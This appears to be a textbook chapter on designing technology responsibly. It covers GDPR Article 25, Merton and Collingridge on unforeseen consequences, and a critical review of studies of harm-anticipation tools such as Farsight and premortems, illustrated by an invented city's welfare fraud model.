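The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive called for security measures at the design stage but didn't extend this to other kinds of protection (Rijo, 2026, *Data protection by design and by default*). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, went further in Article 25 (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

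The first paragraph deals with design. It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the law's data protection principles into practice "in an effective manner". The controller must do this both when it decides how to process the data and during the processing. To judge what is appropriate, it considers the state of the art, the cost, the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's rights, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

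Under the second paragraph, the controller may by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. In particular, the controller must not make data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual intervenes. For example, a new social media profile can't be public until its owner makes it public.

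The third paragraph lets a controller use an approved certificate as part of its evidence that it complies.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets these duties in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). No particular measure is compulsory. The invented city wouldn't have to replace bank statements with signed answers from banks, but it would have to show that whatever it chose was effective. It could consider cost when choosing between measures, but couldn't use cost as a reason for doing nothing. Systems that existed before the GDPR must also comply, and a measure that was once good enough may become inadequate as technology changes.

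A controller can use figures, such as a fall in complaints or the percentage of false positives, to show that a measure works. The EDPB also accepts a written rationale for the controller's assessment. This is reasonable for a small organisation with little data, but it lets a controller demonstrate effectiveness by explaining why it expects a measure to work, without measuring anything.

Article 25 starts to apply when the controller decides on the means of processing. According to Rijo, the EDPB counts buying software as part of this stage, so the city's duty begins before it signs a contract with a supplier. But by then the city has probably decided that it wants fraud scores. Other parts of the GDPR restrict what the city may use data for. Article 25 mainly concerns how to pursue a purpose, so it applies more to the stage before building than to the choice of what to build.

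The article also leaves out many of the people who design systems. If the city buys its model, the city is the controller, and Article 25 does not directly bind the company that built it. An introductory note to the GDPR says only that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection. The EDPB tells controllers to cover this in their contracts, but a small city may have little influence over a large supplier. Rijo reports that EU legislators were trying to close this gap in November 2026.

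EU lawmakers are also negotiating wider changes to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and to add standards for pseudonymisation. The definition matters to designers because Article 25 doesn't apply to data that falls outside it.

### Fines and engineering practice

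Regulators can fine controllers that ignore Article 25. Rijo attributes €240 million of the fine that Meta, Facebook's owner, received in December 2024 to this article, and says that the largest fines concern who can see personal data by default. Fines this large give other companies a good reason to check their settings. But a fine is a judgement about a design already in use, so it doesn't show how many companies looked for privacy problems earlier or whether their users were better off.

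Before the GDPR applied, Bygrave (2017), in an article also called *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, described Article 25 as a qualified duty and predicted that its flaws would probably weaken its influence on how people develop information systems. A few large fines don't disprove this, because fines get the attention of a company's board and the prediction was about the daily work of developers, who may never read the regulation.

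A better test would compare what products collected by default before and after May 2018, and make the same comparison for similar products outside the EU. That would show whether designs had changed. Researchers would also have to follow what happened to the people whose data the products held to find out whether harm had fallen.

### What carries over to AI

Responsible AI by design has taken three practices from privacy by design: starting early, choosing defaults that protect people who do nothing, and writing the assessment down. The GDPR requires a written impact assessment before high-risk processing, and some newer laws require similar documents for AI systems. Protective defaults are useful beyond privacy. For example, continuing payments during an investigation protects applicants who don't know their rights.

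The comparison is weaker on what a team should protect, because privacy has a fairly settled list of principles. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, issued guidelines that the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes as the blueprint for national privacy laws. The GDPR's list covers lawfulness, fairness, transparency, limits on the purpose, amount and storage of data, accuracy, security and accountability. Engineers can disagree about how to apply the list, but they don't have to write a new one for each project.

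"Responsible" covers privacy, safety, equal treatment and usefulness, among other things, and a design that improves one of these can damage another. Suppose the invented city decides not to record nationality because it doesn't need it to check savings. A thief would get less data, and officials couldn't misuse what the city doesn't have. But the city also couldn't find out whether it wrongly selects immigrant applicants more often than others. Amsterdam found a gap of this kind because it could compare nationalities.

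The city could reduce the conflict with something like the identity protector. An independent office would hold the nationalities under pseudonyms, receive the list of wrongly selected applicants under the same pseudonyms, and return only the total for each group. The investigators would never see an individual's nationality. But the office would still hold a file on the nationality of 10,000 people who have applied for welfare, and a later government might want it. The council has to weigh that danger against the chance to detect unequal treatment, and it can't decide just by applying the rule of collecting as little as possible.

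## Why consequences are hard to foresee

Before the invented city's council sets up a file of applicants' nationalities, it has to guess what a government might do with the file in ten years. Most upfront analyses contain such guesses. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, explained why they go wrong in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a problem specific to technology: by the time people know how a technology affects society, they can no longer easily change the technology.

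### Merton's five sources

Merton wrote about all kinds of deliberate action, and he didn't assume that unanticipated consequences must be bad. He named five sources of them, and computing has examples of each.

The simplest reason is ignorance. The founders of the first social networks couldn't observe how hundreds of millions of people would behave on a single network, because none that large existed. Bliss and colleagues list the damage social media did to social interactions among the harms many people failed to anticipate.

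People also fail to foresee consequences because of error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. A company that trains a hiring model on its past decisions assumes that those decisions were good. If its managers used to prefer men, the model may learn to favor men too.

Merton called his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest". People want the intended result so much that they don't consider any other. According to Bliss and colleagues, the companies that introduced automated mortgage approval understood how it could raise lenders' profits but not how it could make access to money more unequal.

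People may also act on a basic value without considering the consequences. Operating systems have features that let an assistive program read the screen and press buttons for a user who can't. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, note that attackers have also exploited these features. A developer who is rightly sure that blind people must be able to use a computer may not ask who else could use the same feature.

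A prediction can lead people to act in ways that keep it from coming true. In the 1990s experts warned that programs that stored years as two digits would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments repaired their software, few serious failures followed, and some people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. A team that foresees a harm and prevents it may be accused of exaggerating too.

More information helps against ignorance and error. It does much less for a lender who has no wish to know about inequality.

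### Unforeseeable, unforeseen and "willfully unforeseen"

Bliss and colleagues similarly distinguish unforeseeable computing harms, which nobody could reasonably have predicted, from unforeseen ones, which the makers could have predicted but missed. They call a harm "willfully unforeseen" when a proper analysis would have found it but incentives or institutions gave people reasons not to look. Companies reward employees for writing code and for benefits close to their own work, and universities reward publications and grants, so few people gain anything by spending a week considering what could go wrong.

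The table gives an example of each from the invented city.

| Kind of harm | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable | Years later, banks change how they report joint accounts, and the model starts counting some couples' savings twice. | Limits on what a wrong score can do, regular checks, and a quick way to switch the model off |
| Unforeseen | Investigators telephone employers to check wages, and some employers dismiss the applicants. | Asking applicants beforehand, step-by-step methods, and examples from other cities |
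| Willfully unforeseen | The supplier earns a bonus for every error the model finds and never counts the honest households it selects. | A different contract, an outside reviewer, or liability for the harm |

A workshop would produce a list of harms that the supplier still has a financial reason to ignore. Liability may compensate a couple whose savings the model counted twice, but it can't help a team predict harms that nobody could have foreseen.

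The boundaries are blurred because a month of analysis may reveal a harm that nobody could foresee in an afternoon. An analyst who asked what would happen if the banks' data changed might have found the joint-account problem without knowing how the banks would change it. Almost any harm seems foreseeable after an accident, so a better guide is records from the time, which can show whether anyone raised the problem, whether the team had the money to investigate, and who stood to lose from an investigation. Bliss and colleagues say that many harms were arguably willfully unforeseen, but they offer no such records for mortgages or hiring, so it is unclear how common this is.

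### The Collingridge dilemma

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions are rarely met together. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes him as writing that at an early stage in a technology's development, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that once the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

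Collingridge's example was the car. Changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the effects of air pollution or leaded petrol. Later everybody could see the problems, but by then roads, filling stations and commutes depended on the car. He called this entrenchment, meaning that changing one established technology requires changing many others that have grown up around it.

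Forecasts can make entrenchment worse. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners fear a shortage, so they forecast demand on the high side and build large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast look right. The invented city's yearly retraining creates a similar feedback loop.

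Collingridge concluded that people should stop trying to predict and instead make decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and costs little to put right. He advised keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost, and choosing many small units over a few very large ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

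A decision to rely on software may not be corrigible in Collingridge's sense, even if the software is easy to change, because mistakes can take a long time to discover. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could presumably have switched off its fraud detection system in a day, but it took more than two years to discover that most of the fraud flags were false.

### Can correction replace foresight?

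Croy argues that correction itself depends on prediction, so a team can't simply skip the upfront analysis and spend the money on monitoring, as Collingridge's view might suggest. A government that couldn't foresee smog in 1908 couldn't have known to monitor it or estimated what monitoring would cost. Developers can't spend everything on detecting errors, and to decide how much to spend, they need some idea of how often errors will happen and how bad they will be. If they knew nothing at all, they would have no basis for choosing one design over another.

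Collingridge answered part of this problem by arguing that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. For example, a one-year contract is easier to leave than a ten-year contract, whatever goes wrong. But Croy replies that flexibility is expensive, and that people can judge whether it is worth paying for only from the mistakes they expect.

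The invented city can put a figure on that price. Suppose that 20% of all applications contain errors, and that the city chooses 100 of its 1,000 investigations at random instead of by score. The random cases let it find errors that the model misses, and they break the circle in which the model learns only from its own selections. They also cost something:

| | All 1,000 chosen by the model | 900 by the model, 100 at random |
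|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 600 | 540 + 20 = 560 |
| Households investigated needlessly | 400 | 360 + 80 = 440 |

This assumes that the model would have been as accurate on the 100 cases it gives up as on the rest. If those were its least certain choices, giving them up would add fewer needless investigations. Either way, the city carries out extra needless investigations to keep the model correctable, and it can justify them only if it has some reason to fear that the model will go wrong without anyone noticing.

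A team that can correct a system later still has to analyze possible harms upfront, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will fail. It needs to work out who would notice a failure, how soon, and whether anyone could repair the damage. This is easier, except where the damage is permanent. For example, a city can repay a family's missing benefits, but it can't return the home the family lost if someone else now rents it.

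Croy ends by recommending a milder version of Collingridge's advice: including some correctable options among those under development and starting to monitor early. For education in the 1990s, he preferred programs that helped teachers make decisions to programs that decided for them, because a teacher can adapt when something unexpected happens. The same reasoning supports using a fraud model to advise caseworkers, provided they remain willing to disagree with it.

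The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) points out that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". An electric car was a new product in 1990, but Croy notes that people could foresee its effects much better than those of a car in 1908.

Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a new technology often does harm in a way that is already understood. For example, chemists know what burning fuel releases and where the pollutants go, whatever the design of a new engine. He thinks most of the successes in managing environmental and safety risks since the 1970s were of this type. The hardest cases to foresee involved a newly discovered way of causing harm. Smog is one of them, because scientists didn't work out how exhaust fumes produce it until the 1950s.

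Upfront analysis should therefore work best where a new AI system could do harm in a familiar way. Any system that selects people for investigation will select some of them wrongly, and any store of bank statements may leak. The city can foresee these harms without understanding how the model works.

### Scale and adaptation

A team can test a system before release, but the tests can't show how people will behave once they have it. Bliss and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which may use less energy per mile but lead people to travel more. If each mile takes 25% less energy and people travel 40% further, total energy use is 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 times what it was, a 5% increase.

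The effect is usually smaller. Parson cites research in which extra driving undid up to a third of the fuel savings from more efficient cars, which would still leave about 17% in this example. Engineers on a test track can measure only the 25%, because the extra driving depends on where people decide to live and work.

People adapt to a fraud model too. Once applicants hear that large cash withdrawals raise their fraud score, dishonest ones may withdraw smaller sums, while an honest applicant who has just paid a builder in cash may decide not to apply. Developers can learn little about either reaction from the model's accuracy on last year's records.

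Scale also makes consequences hard to foresee, even if nobody adapts to the system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 out of 100,000 conversations. Careful testers who hold 1,000 conversations have only about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If the public then holds 10 million conversations a day, the chatbot will give such advice about 100 times a day.

### Distance and optimism

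Many harms are obvious to the people who suffer them. Bliss and colleagues observe that those who create computing technology are often far removed from those people, and that few projects routinely bring the two groups together. A welfare applicant could easily tell the city what happens when an investigator calls an employer, but a software engineer with a permanent job might never think of it.

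Value sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders, who usually get little attention in conventional design. But asking people for their reactions isn't enough. *The moral psychology of value sensitive design* (2018) reviews evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable for unfamiliar technology. One remedy it discusses is to imagine the system as a person and ask how that person would behave. People might accept a "risk score" without much thought, but most would object to an official who read 10,000 families' bank statements and never explained a decision.

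The same work reports that biases can also make people too negative about a new technology, at least in debates about drugs and devices that enhance thinking. Makers have more reason to be too positive. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought scientific experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. They also describe his account of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Because one expert dominated the field, few others could correct the mistake.

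A forecast can be too optimistic without anyone making a false statement. Parson describes a theory about fisheries, in which nobody knows exactly how many fish can safely be caught and political pressure favours the estimates that allow more fishing. In the invented city, a supplier might expect 50% to 70% of the selected applications to contain errors. If the budget is based on 70%, the council will plan for 300 needless investigations a year when there could be 500. Competition makes this worse, because a supplier that quotes 50% may lose the contract to one that quotes 70%.

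### General-purpose models

The uses of a general-purpose model aren't fixed when its developer designs it, so to anticipate harm the developer would have to foresee how people will react to products that don't exist yet. Parson finds that people's reactions matter most to the risks when an innovation, such as the smartphone or gene editing, creates a general capability. He also warns against debating a whole field under one name. "Artificial intelligence" covers both a welfare score and a chatbot, which have quite different risks, so an assessment of "AI" in general would be of little use to the makers of either.

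Developers also don't fully know what a model will be able to do. They can train smaller models first and extrapolate, which works fairly well for a model's average error in predicting text, but less well for particular abilities. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task from about 12% to about 82%.

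| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Developers who tested a small model with 80% accuracy per step on a whole 20-step task would see it fail almost every time, and might not expect a larger model to succeed. They could test single steps instead, but small errors in forecasting the larger model's accuracy would still matter. If they expect 93% accuracy per step and the finished model reaches 97%, it will complete 54% of the tasks instead of 23%. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the model can't correct its mistakes, although real models sometimes can. The developers would also have to choose the right task to test, which they can't do if they haven't thought of the ability.

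Much of the important evidence arrives after training, when the developer has already spent most of the money. This happened when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The largest models have every feature that Collingridge distrusted: they take a long time to prepare, cost a great deal, come as one large unit and need specialised data centres.

How a company releases a model affects how easily it can correct a mistake. The company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although customers who have built products on it will object. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. The company can weigh the two forms of release before training begins, because it doesn't need to predict the model's abilities to see this difference.

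A developer can decide in advance which abilities to test for, which results would stop a release, and who may overrule that decision. Parson recommends that assessors ask "how might people want to use this capability?" and treat disciplined speculation as a respectable part of the debate. Each customer needs to analyze its own product, such as a chatbot that answers questions about welfare.

### Planning for surprise

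Responsible innovation is an approach to research and technology policy based on the premise that prediction will often fail. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out an influential version with four parts. Anticipation means exploring what might happen without claiming to know what will. Inclusion means involving people whom experts would otherwise leave out. Reflexivity means that institutions examine their own assumptions and motives. Responsiveness means being able to change course when values or circumstances change. In the invented city, this would mean that applicants' complaints could lead the council to alter or stop the model.

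Genus and Stirling see Collingridge's idea of correctability in that last part, but think the field has neglected much of the rest of his work and pays too little attention to power. Officials may invite the public to discuss how to carry out a plan after the important decision, whether to have the plan at all, has been made elsewhere. Genus and Stirling would judge a project less by its predicted outcomes than by qualities people can see now, such as whether it is open, flexible and reversible. Liebert and Schmidt add that people can assess a project's purposes today, even if its consequences lie in the future. The council doesn't need a forecast to discuss whether the city should be looking for fraud or for missing documents.

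These approaches have limits. Liebert and Schmidt warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might develop no new technologies. Genus and Stirling concede that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems like climate change, which require large, rapid ones. They also note that Collingridge never explained how to identify everyone affected or give them real influence.

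Scenario methods help teams anticipate harm. *Design fiction* imagines a future with the technology in it, including its politics, while card sets give a team questions to discuss, such as what would happen if people used the system in another country. A scenario that never comes true can still be useful if it reveals an assumption the team can check. But design fiction can exaggerate and is difficult to evaluate, and Pang and Reinecke point out that existing tools rely on users already knowing enough to anticipate consequences. In interviews with 20 computer science researchers, they and their colleagues found that none routinely used such tools, although many wanted to anticipate harm. Pang and Reinecke suggest showing developers well-organised examples of past incidents, which experiments can test.

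A team can also limit damage without knowing what will cause it, as the designers of the opt-in service did. Parson describes how nuclear and aviation engineers can't calculate every path to a disaster, so they add several layers of protection to equipment, procedures and training to keep one failure from leading to the next. Some of these layers may be unnecessary, but he considers the approach successful in both industries. It works because everybody agrees on what they are trying to prevent.

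That agreement is missing when nobody recognises the harm. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons widely before scientists discovered in the 1970s that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. A company that thought the chemicals were harmless had little reason to limit leaks. For such cases, Croy suggests choosing what to monitor based on what people value, and not only on a list of predicted harms. The city could record how many entitled families apply for welfare and how many lose their homes, as well as how many the model wrongly selects. If applications suddenly fell, officials would have a reason to investigate even if no one had predicted the cause.

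## Experiments on helping people foresee harm

Pang and Reinecke suggested that developers would foresee more harm if they could see well-organised examples of past incidents. Researchers can test ideas like this by helping some people and not others, then counting the harms each group lists. The kinds of help they have tried include software, ethics lessons and an unusual way of running a meeting. People who had help usually listed more harms, but it is harder to say whether their lists were better.

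### Farsight

Many people now make AI applications just by writing instructions, called a prompt, for a language model. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked ten Google employees who do this whether they thought about harm while writing prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually did, while three of the four with expertise did.

Farsight appears beside the prompt as someone writes it. It finds news reports of similar applications in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses and harms. The user can open a diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and from them to harms, and can correct, delete or add to any part. A smaller version, Farsight Lite, has the news and the suggestions but no diagram.

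Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes alone, listing harms that an email-shortening tool could cause. They then examined a toxic-text detector, 14 of them using Farsight, 14 using Farsight Lite, and 14 using a written guide that combined a Microsoft exercise with a list of 20 types of harm. Finally, everyone worked alone again for up to ten minutes, on a tool that summarises articles. Nobody had help in the first or last task, so the difference between them reflects what people had learned rather than what the software had written for them.

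| Help in the middle task | Average change in harms listed alone |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The group that used the guide had the same practice and the same tasks as the others, but its lists of harms did not grow. Without that comparison, the two increases could have been explained by practice, or by an article summariser having more ways to cause harm than an email tool.

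This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, but not whether the groups differed from one another. One group's change can be clearly above zero and another's not, even when the two changes don't clearly differ. The gap here is large, so a direct test might well have confirmed it. Second, three people in the guide group listed fewer harms at the end, and the researchers suspect that the guide had tired them. If so, tiredness may have cancelled out a benefit from practice in this group. A fourth group that examined the toxicity detector without help would have shown the effect of practice alone.

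Wang and colleagues write that the full version of Farsight was more effective than Farsight Lite on all measures, but their own figures show that the people who used Farsight Lite gained more.

Twenty-eight of the participants then tried a second tool, this time considering a maths tutor. They listed about four more harms while using either version of Farsight than while using the guide. This is weaker evidence of foresight, because the language model had written many of those harms and participants only had to agree with them.

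In the recordings, most people at first looked for harms by starting from ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary, much as an FMEA team would. Afterwards more of them started from a person in a situation, such as a student using the summariser for homework. All three tools encouraged this change, so even the guide taught people something that the count didn't measure. The full version of Farsight did the most to make people think of indirect stakeholders and of harms that lead to further harms. One participant admitted starting with a very American point of view: "I hadn't even conceived of the government using this to monitor my phone."

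### What the raters could not agree on

A longer list could just contain more nonsense, so Wang and colleagues had seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rate all 989 harms from the study. Three raters scored each harm from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity, without knowing which tool had produced it. The average scores did not change significantly in any group, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the harms stayed the same.

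That conclusion depends on the raters agreeing about quality, but they barely did. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of such agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters sort 200 harms into likely and unlikely, and each calls half of them likely.

| | Second rater: likely | Second rater: unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: likely | 57 | 43 |
| First rater: unlikely | 43 | 57 |

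Suppose two raters sort 200 harms into two grades and agree on 114. If they had tossed coins, they would have agreed on about 100, so they beat chance by 14. Perfect agreement would beat it by 100. Kappa is the first margin divided by the second, 14 ÷ 100 = 0.14, which is the figure Wang and colleagues report for likelihood. For severity they report 0.09, equivalent to 109 agreements in this example. Their raters used four grades, and the calculation gave partial credit for near misses, but the meaning is much the same.

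One participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. The higher scores may have come from raters who knew something about journalists using AI summaries. In that case the disagreement partly reflects what the raters knew, and adding more raters would make the average steadier without showing whose judgement to trust. Wang and colleagues suggest also asking people whom the application might affect, and describe the ratings in their study as a first step.

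With ratings this noisy, the study could miss a real improvement or a real decline. Comparing average severity can also hide an improvement. Suppose someone lists four harms with severities of 2, 2, 3 and 3, then uses a tool and adds two more with severities of 1 and 4. The average is 2.5 both times, although the second list includes a grave harm that wasn't in the first. For a team about to build something, finding that harm may matter more than finding all the others. So Farsight may have improved people's lists, even though the study can only show that it made them longer.

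### Catalogues and invented stories

Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested the value of examples more directly in *BLIP*. They used a language model to collect about 5,700 summaries of undesirable consequences from online articles, in magazines such as *WIRED*, and to sort them by the part of life they affected. Nine computer science researchers listed consequences in a broad field, such as social media, from memory and by searching online. Using the catalogue, they then added an average of 7.00 new ones.

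It isn't surprising that 5,700 examples helped. The result shows that a good catalogue saves people a lot of searching, but foreseeing a harm in a new product is different from finding one that has already happened. A second study came closer to testing foresight. Six researchers used the catalogue to look for consequences relevant to their own projects, and all of them found several, in less than 15 minutes on average. Some could immediately act on what they found.

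A catalogue of this kind also depends on what journalists report. In the invented city, a technology magazine is unlikely to report that an employer dismissed a welfare applicant after a call from an investigator.

AHA!, an earlier system that Farsight builds on, avoids this limit by having a language model make up the examples. For a planned classifier, such as the city's fraud model, it lists the people affected and generates short scenarios about them. According to Wang and colleagues, its creators evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers. These specialists can judge whether the scenarios seem plausible or useful, but their opinions don't show whether a developer who reads the scenarios will foresee more harms.

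*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses similar short stories to connect harms with their technical causes. In the study, 251 students read stories about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring. Each story described one kind of bias from the position of one person or organisation, and the students chose up to two harms from a fixed list. About 16 students answered each question. When a diagnostic model was too simple, 80% chose damage to the patient's health and well-being. When a company had tested its hiring model on unbalanced data, 72% chose a lost opportunity for the applicant.

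Neither answer required much insight, because the students had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm and only had to recognise a harm in a list, not think of one. The list also restricted what they could express. In four of the five stories about a hospital's own position, at least half of the students chose damage to "health and well-being", although a hospital has no health of its own. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to the hospital's reputation, which was not on the list.

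The researchers then tested whether different biases led students to choose different harms, in eight combinations of setting and stakeholder. Only one result was significant at the usual 5% level. Four more were significant at the looser 10% level, which the researchers had adopted because the sample was small. The study can't show that ECHO improves foresight, because it did not compare people who used ECHO with people who didn't. ECHO may still be a good way of organising opinions about harm.

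### Brainstorming in teams

Teams usually make the decisions about a product. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, reviewed eight studies of AI tools for impact assessment and found that all the tools assisted people individually. They therefore designed AI help for groups, with advice from 28 people in five workshops, and tested it with 54 others in ten more workshops.

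The teams used established methods for thinking about the future. In a Futures Wheel, a team writes the technology in the middle of a page, puts its consequences in a ring around it, then adds the consequences of those consequences. In empathy mapping, the team chooses one affected person and writes down what they would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Only some of the teams had help from AI.

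The help improved both the quality of the assessments and the participants' experience when teams discussed a chatbot companion, but it made little difference to quality when they discussed a system for allocating donated kidneys. Govers and colleagues think current AI may be less useful for tasks that require deep expertise. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in risk and in familiarity to most people, and two examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If expertise is the reason, the invented city should expect little from such help, because many of the harms of its fraud model depend on benefit rules and on how local investigators work.

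Participants used the AI less while coming up with ideas than later, when they grouped the ideas and chose mitigations. They also preferred to decide when to ask for help. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints at the start and step in unasked only when a team is stuck.

This seems at odds with the design of Farsight, which presents a language model's suggestions before the user has thought of any. Several of the Google employees were grateful for those suggestions. Perhaps a person working alone needs a starting point more than a group does, since members of a group can prompt one another, but neither study tested this.

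### Ethical theories and product roadmaps

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, changed the questions people ask instead of giving them a tool. In their study, 71 students worked on three products: a bike courier app for food delivery, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. The students first made a product roadmap, a company's plan of which features to add and when, and then considered the product from the viewpoint of three ethical theories.

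Utilitarians judge an action by its consequences, so people first list the benefits and harms the product would have if many people used it. Virtue ethics is about character, so they next ask how years of use would change people's habits and personalities. Deontology is about duties, so they then ask which of their own principles everyone ought to follow and whether the product is consistent with them. For the invented city, people listing harms would probably identify the 400 needless investigations. When they consider habits, they might realize that caseworkers who rely on scores gradually stop judging cases themselves. When they consider principles, they might arrive at the rule that nobody should face an investigation without knowing why.

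The students had more than three times as many ideas about values with the theories as with the roadmap. Their ideas were also more varied and more original, and they anticipated negative effects on a wider range of people. But the count of ideas includes good values, such as freedom, personal growth and human contact, so it doesn't mean they foresaw three times as many harms.

The figure is hard to interpret because all the students made the roadmap before they used the theories. By the time they reached the theories, they knew the product better, had already thought about it once, and had received extra teaching on what sort of thing to look for. Any of these could have lengthened their lists, even if the theories themselves didn't help. Bednar and Spiekermann could have separated the effects by having half the students begin with the theories, or by giving another group an equally long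 lesson on something else before a second attempt at the roadmap.

Part of the increase may also come from comparing the combined ideas from three theories with those from one roadmap. A student who has five ideas with the roadmap and five with each theory has 15 from the theories, three times as many, even though no single theory produced more than the roadmap. Making a roadmap also involves listing features, so it is unsurprising that people who make one write down few values.

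The comparison is still realistic. In a 2020/2021 survey that Bednar and Spiekermann cite, 89% of product managers listed maintaining the roadmap among their activities. If companies plan their products with a roadmap that rarely makes anyone think about freedom or human contact, adding three questions to it takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, whichever part of the lesson produced the ideas.

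### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method for managers in Harvard Business Review (2007). The leader presents the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the team has a full list, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

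In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not show whether the extra ones were right. Klein cited it in support of the premortem, writing that treating a future event as if it had happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%. His figure has become popular, but *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, corrects it.

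Later experiments provide better support. The most relevant is by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which *The premortem* describes in detail. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed as usual and others held a premortem, both for 45 minutes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan.

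Gallop and Bischoff had based the plan on a real project, so they could also judge whether the teams' reasons were correct by checking them against what had gone wrong. The premortem teams were better at finding serious, hard-to-predict problems that the people on the real project had missed. However, all the teams worked on the same case, and a different project might have favoured ordinary brainstorming.

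Most of the other studies measure confidence in a plan. In an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010), also summarised in *The premortem*, 178 students assessed a university's plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a plan for handling a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual premortems did not detectably differ in their effect on confidence.

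Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Someone who loses confidence in a good plan now judges it less accurately. In related work, earlier researchers reported that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, repeated the study and did not find the effect.

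A premortem can also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a design team might behave differently. But a team that blames an imagined scandal on careless users or another department's bad data may see no reason to change its own design.

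One of Klein's examples suggests why the method can work anyway. In a military software project, a previously silent team member pointed out during the premortem that the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. The team had all the knowledge it needed, and the premortem made it acceptable to share. That helps less when the knowledge is missing, for example when nobody on the city's team has ever applied for welfare.

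The wording of the question also matters. A fraud model may meet its deadline and budget while harming hundreds of honest families, and a team that asks only why the project failed may never discuss that harm. The city's officials would do better to imagine that the model worked as planned and that a newspaper has published an investigation into how it hurt people.

### After the session

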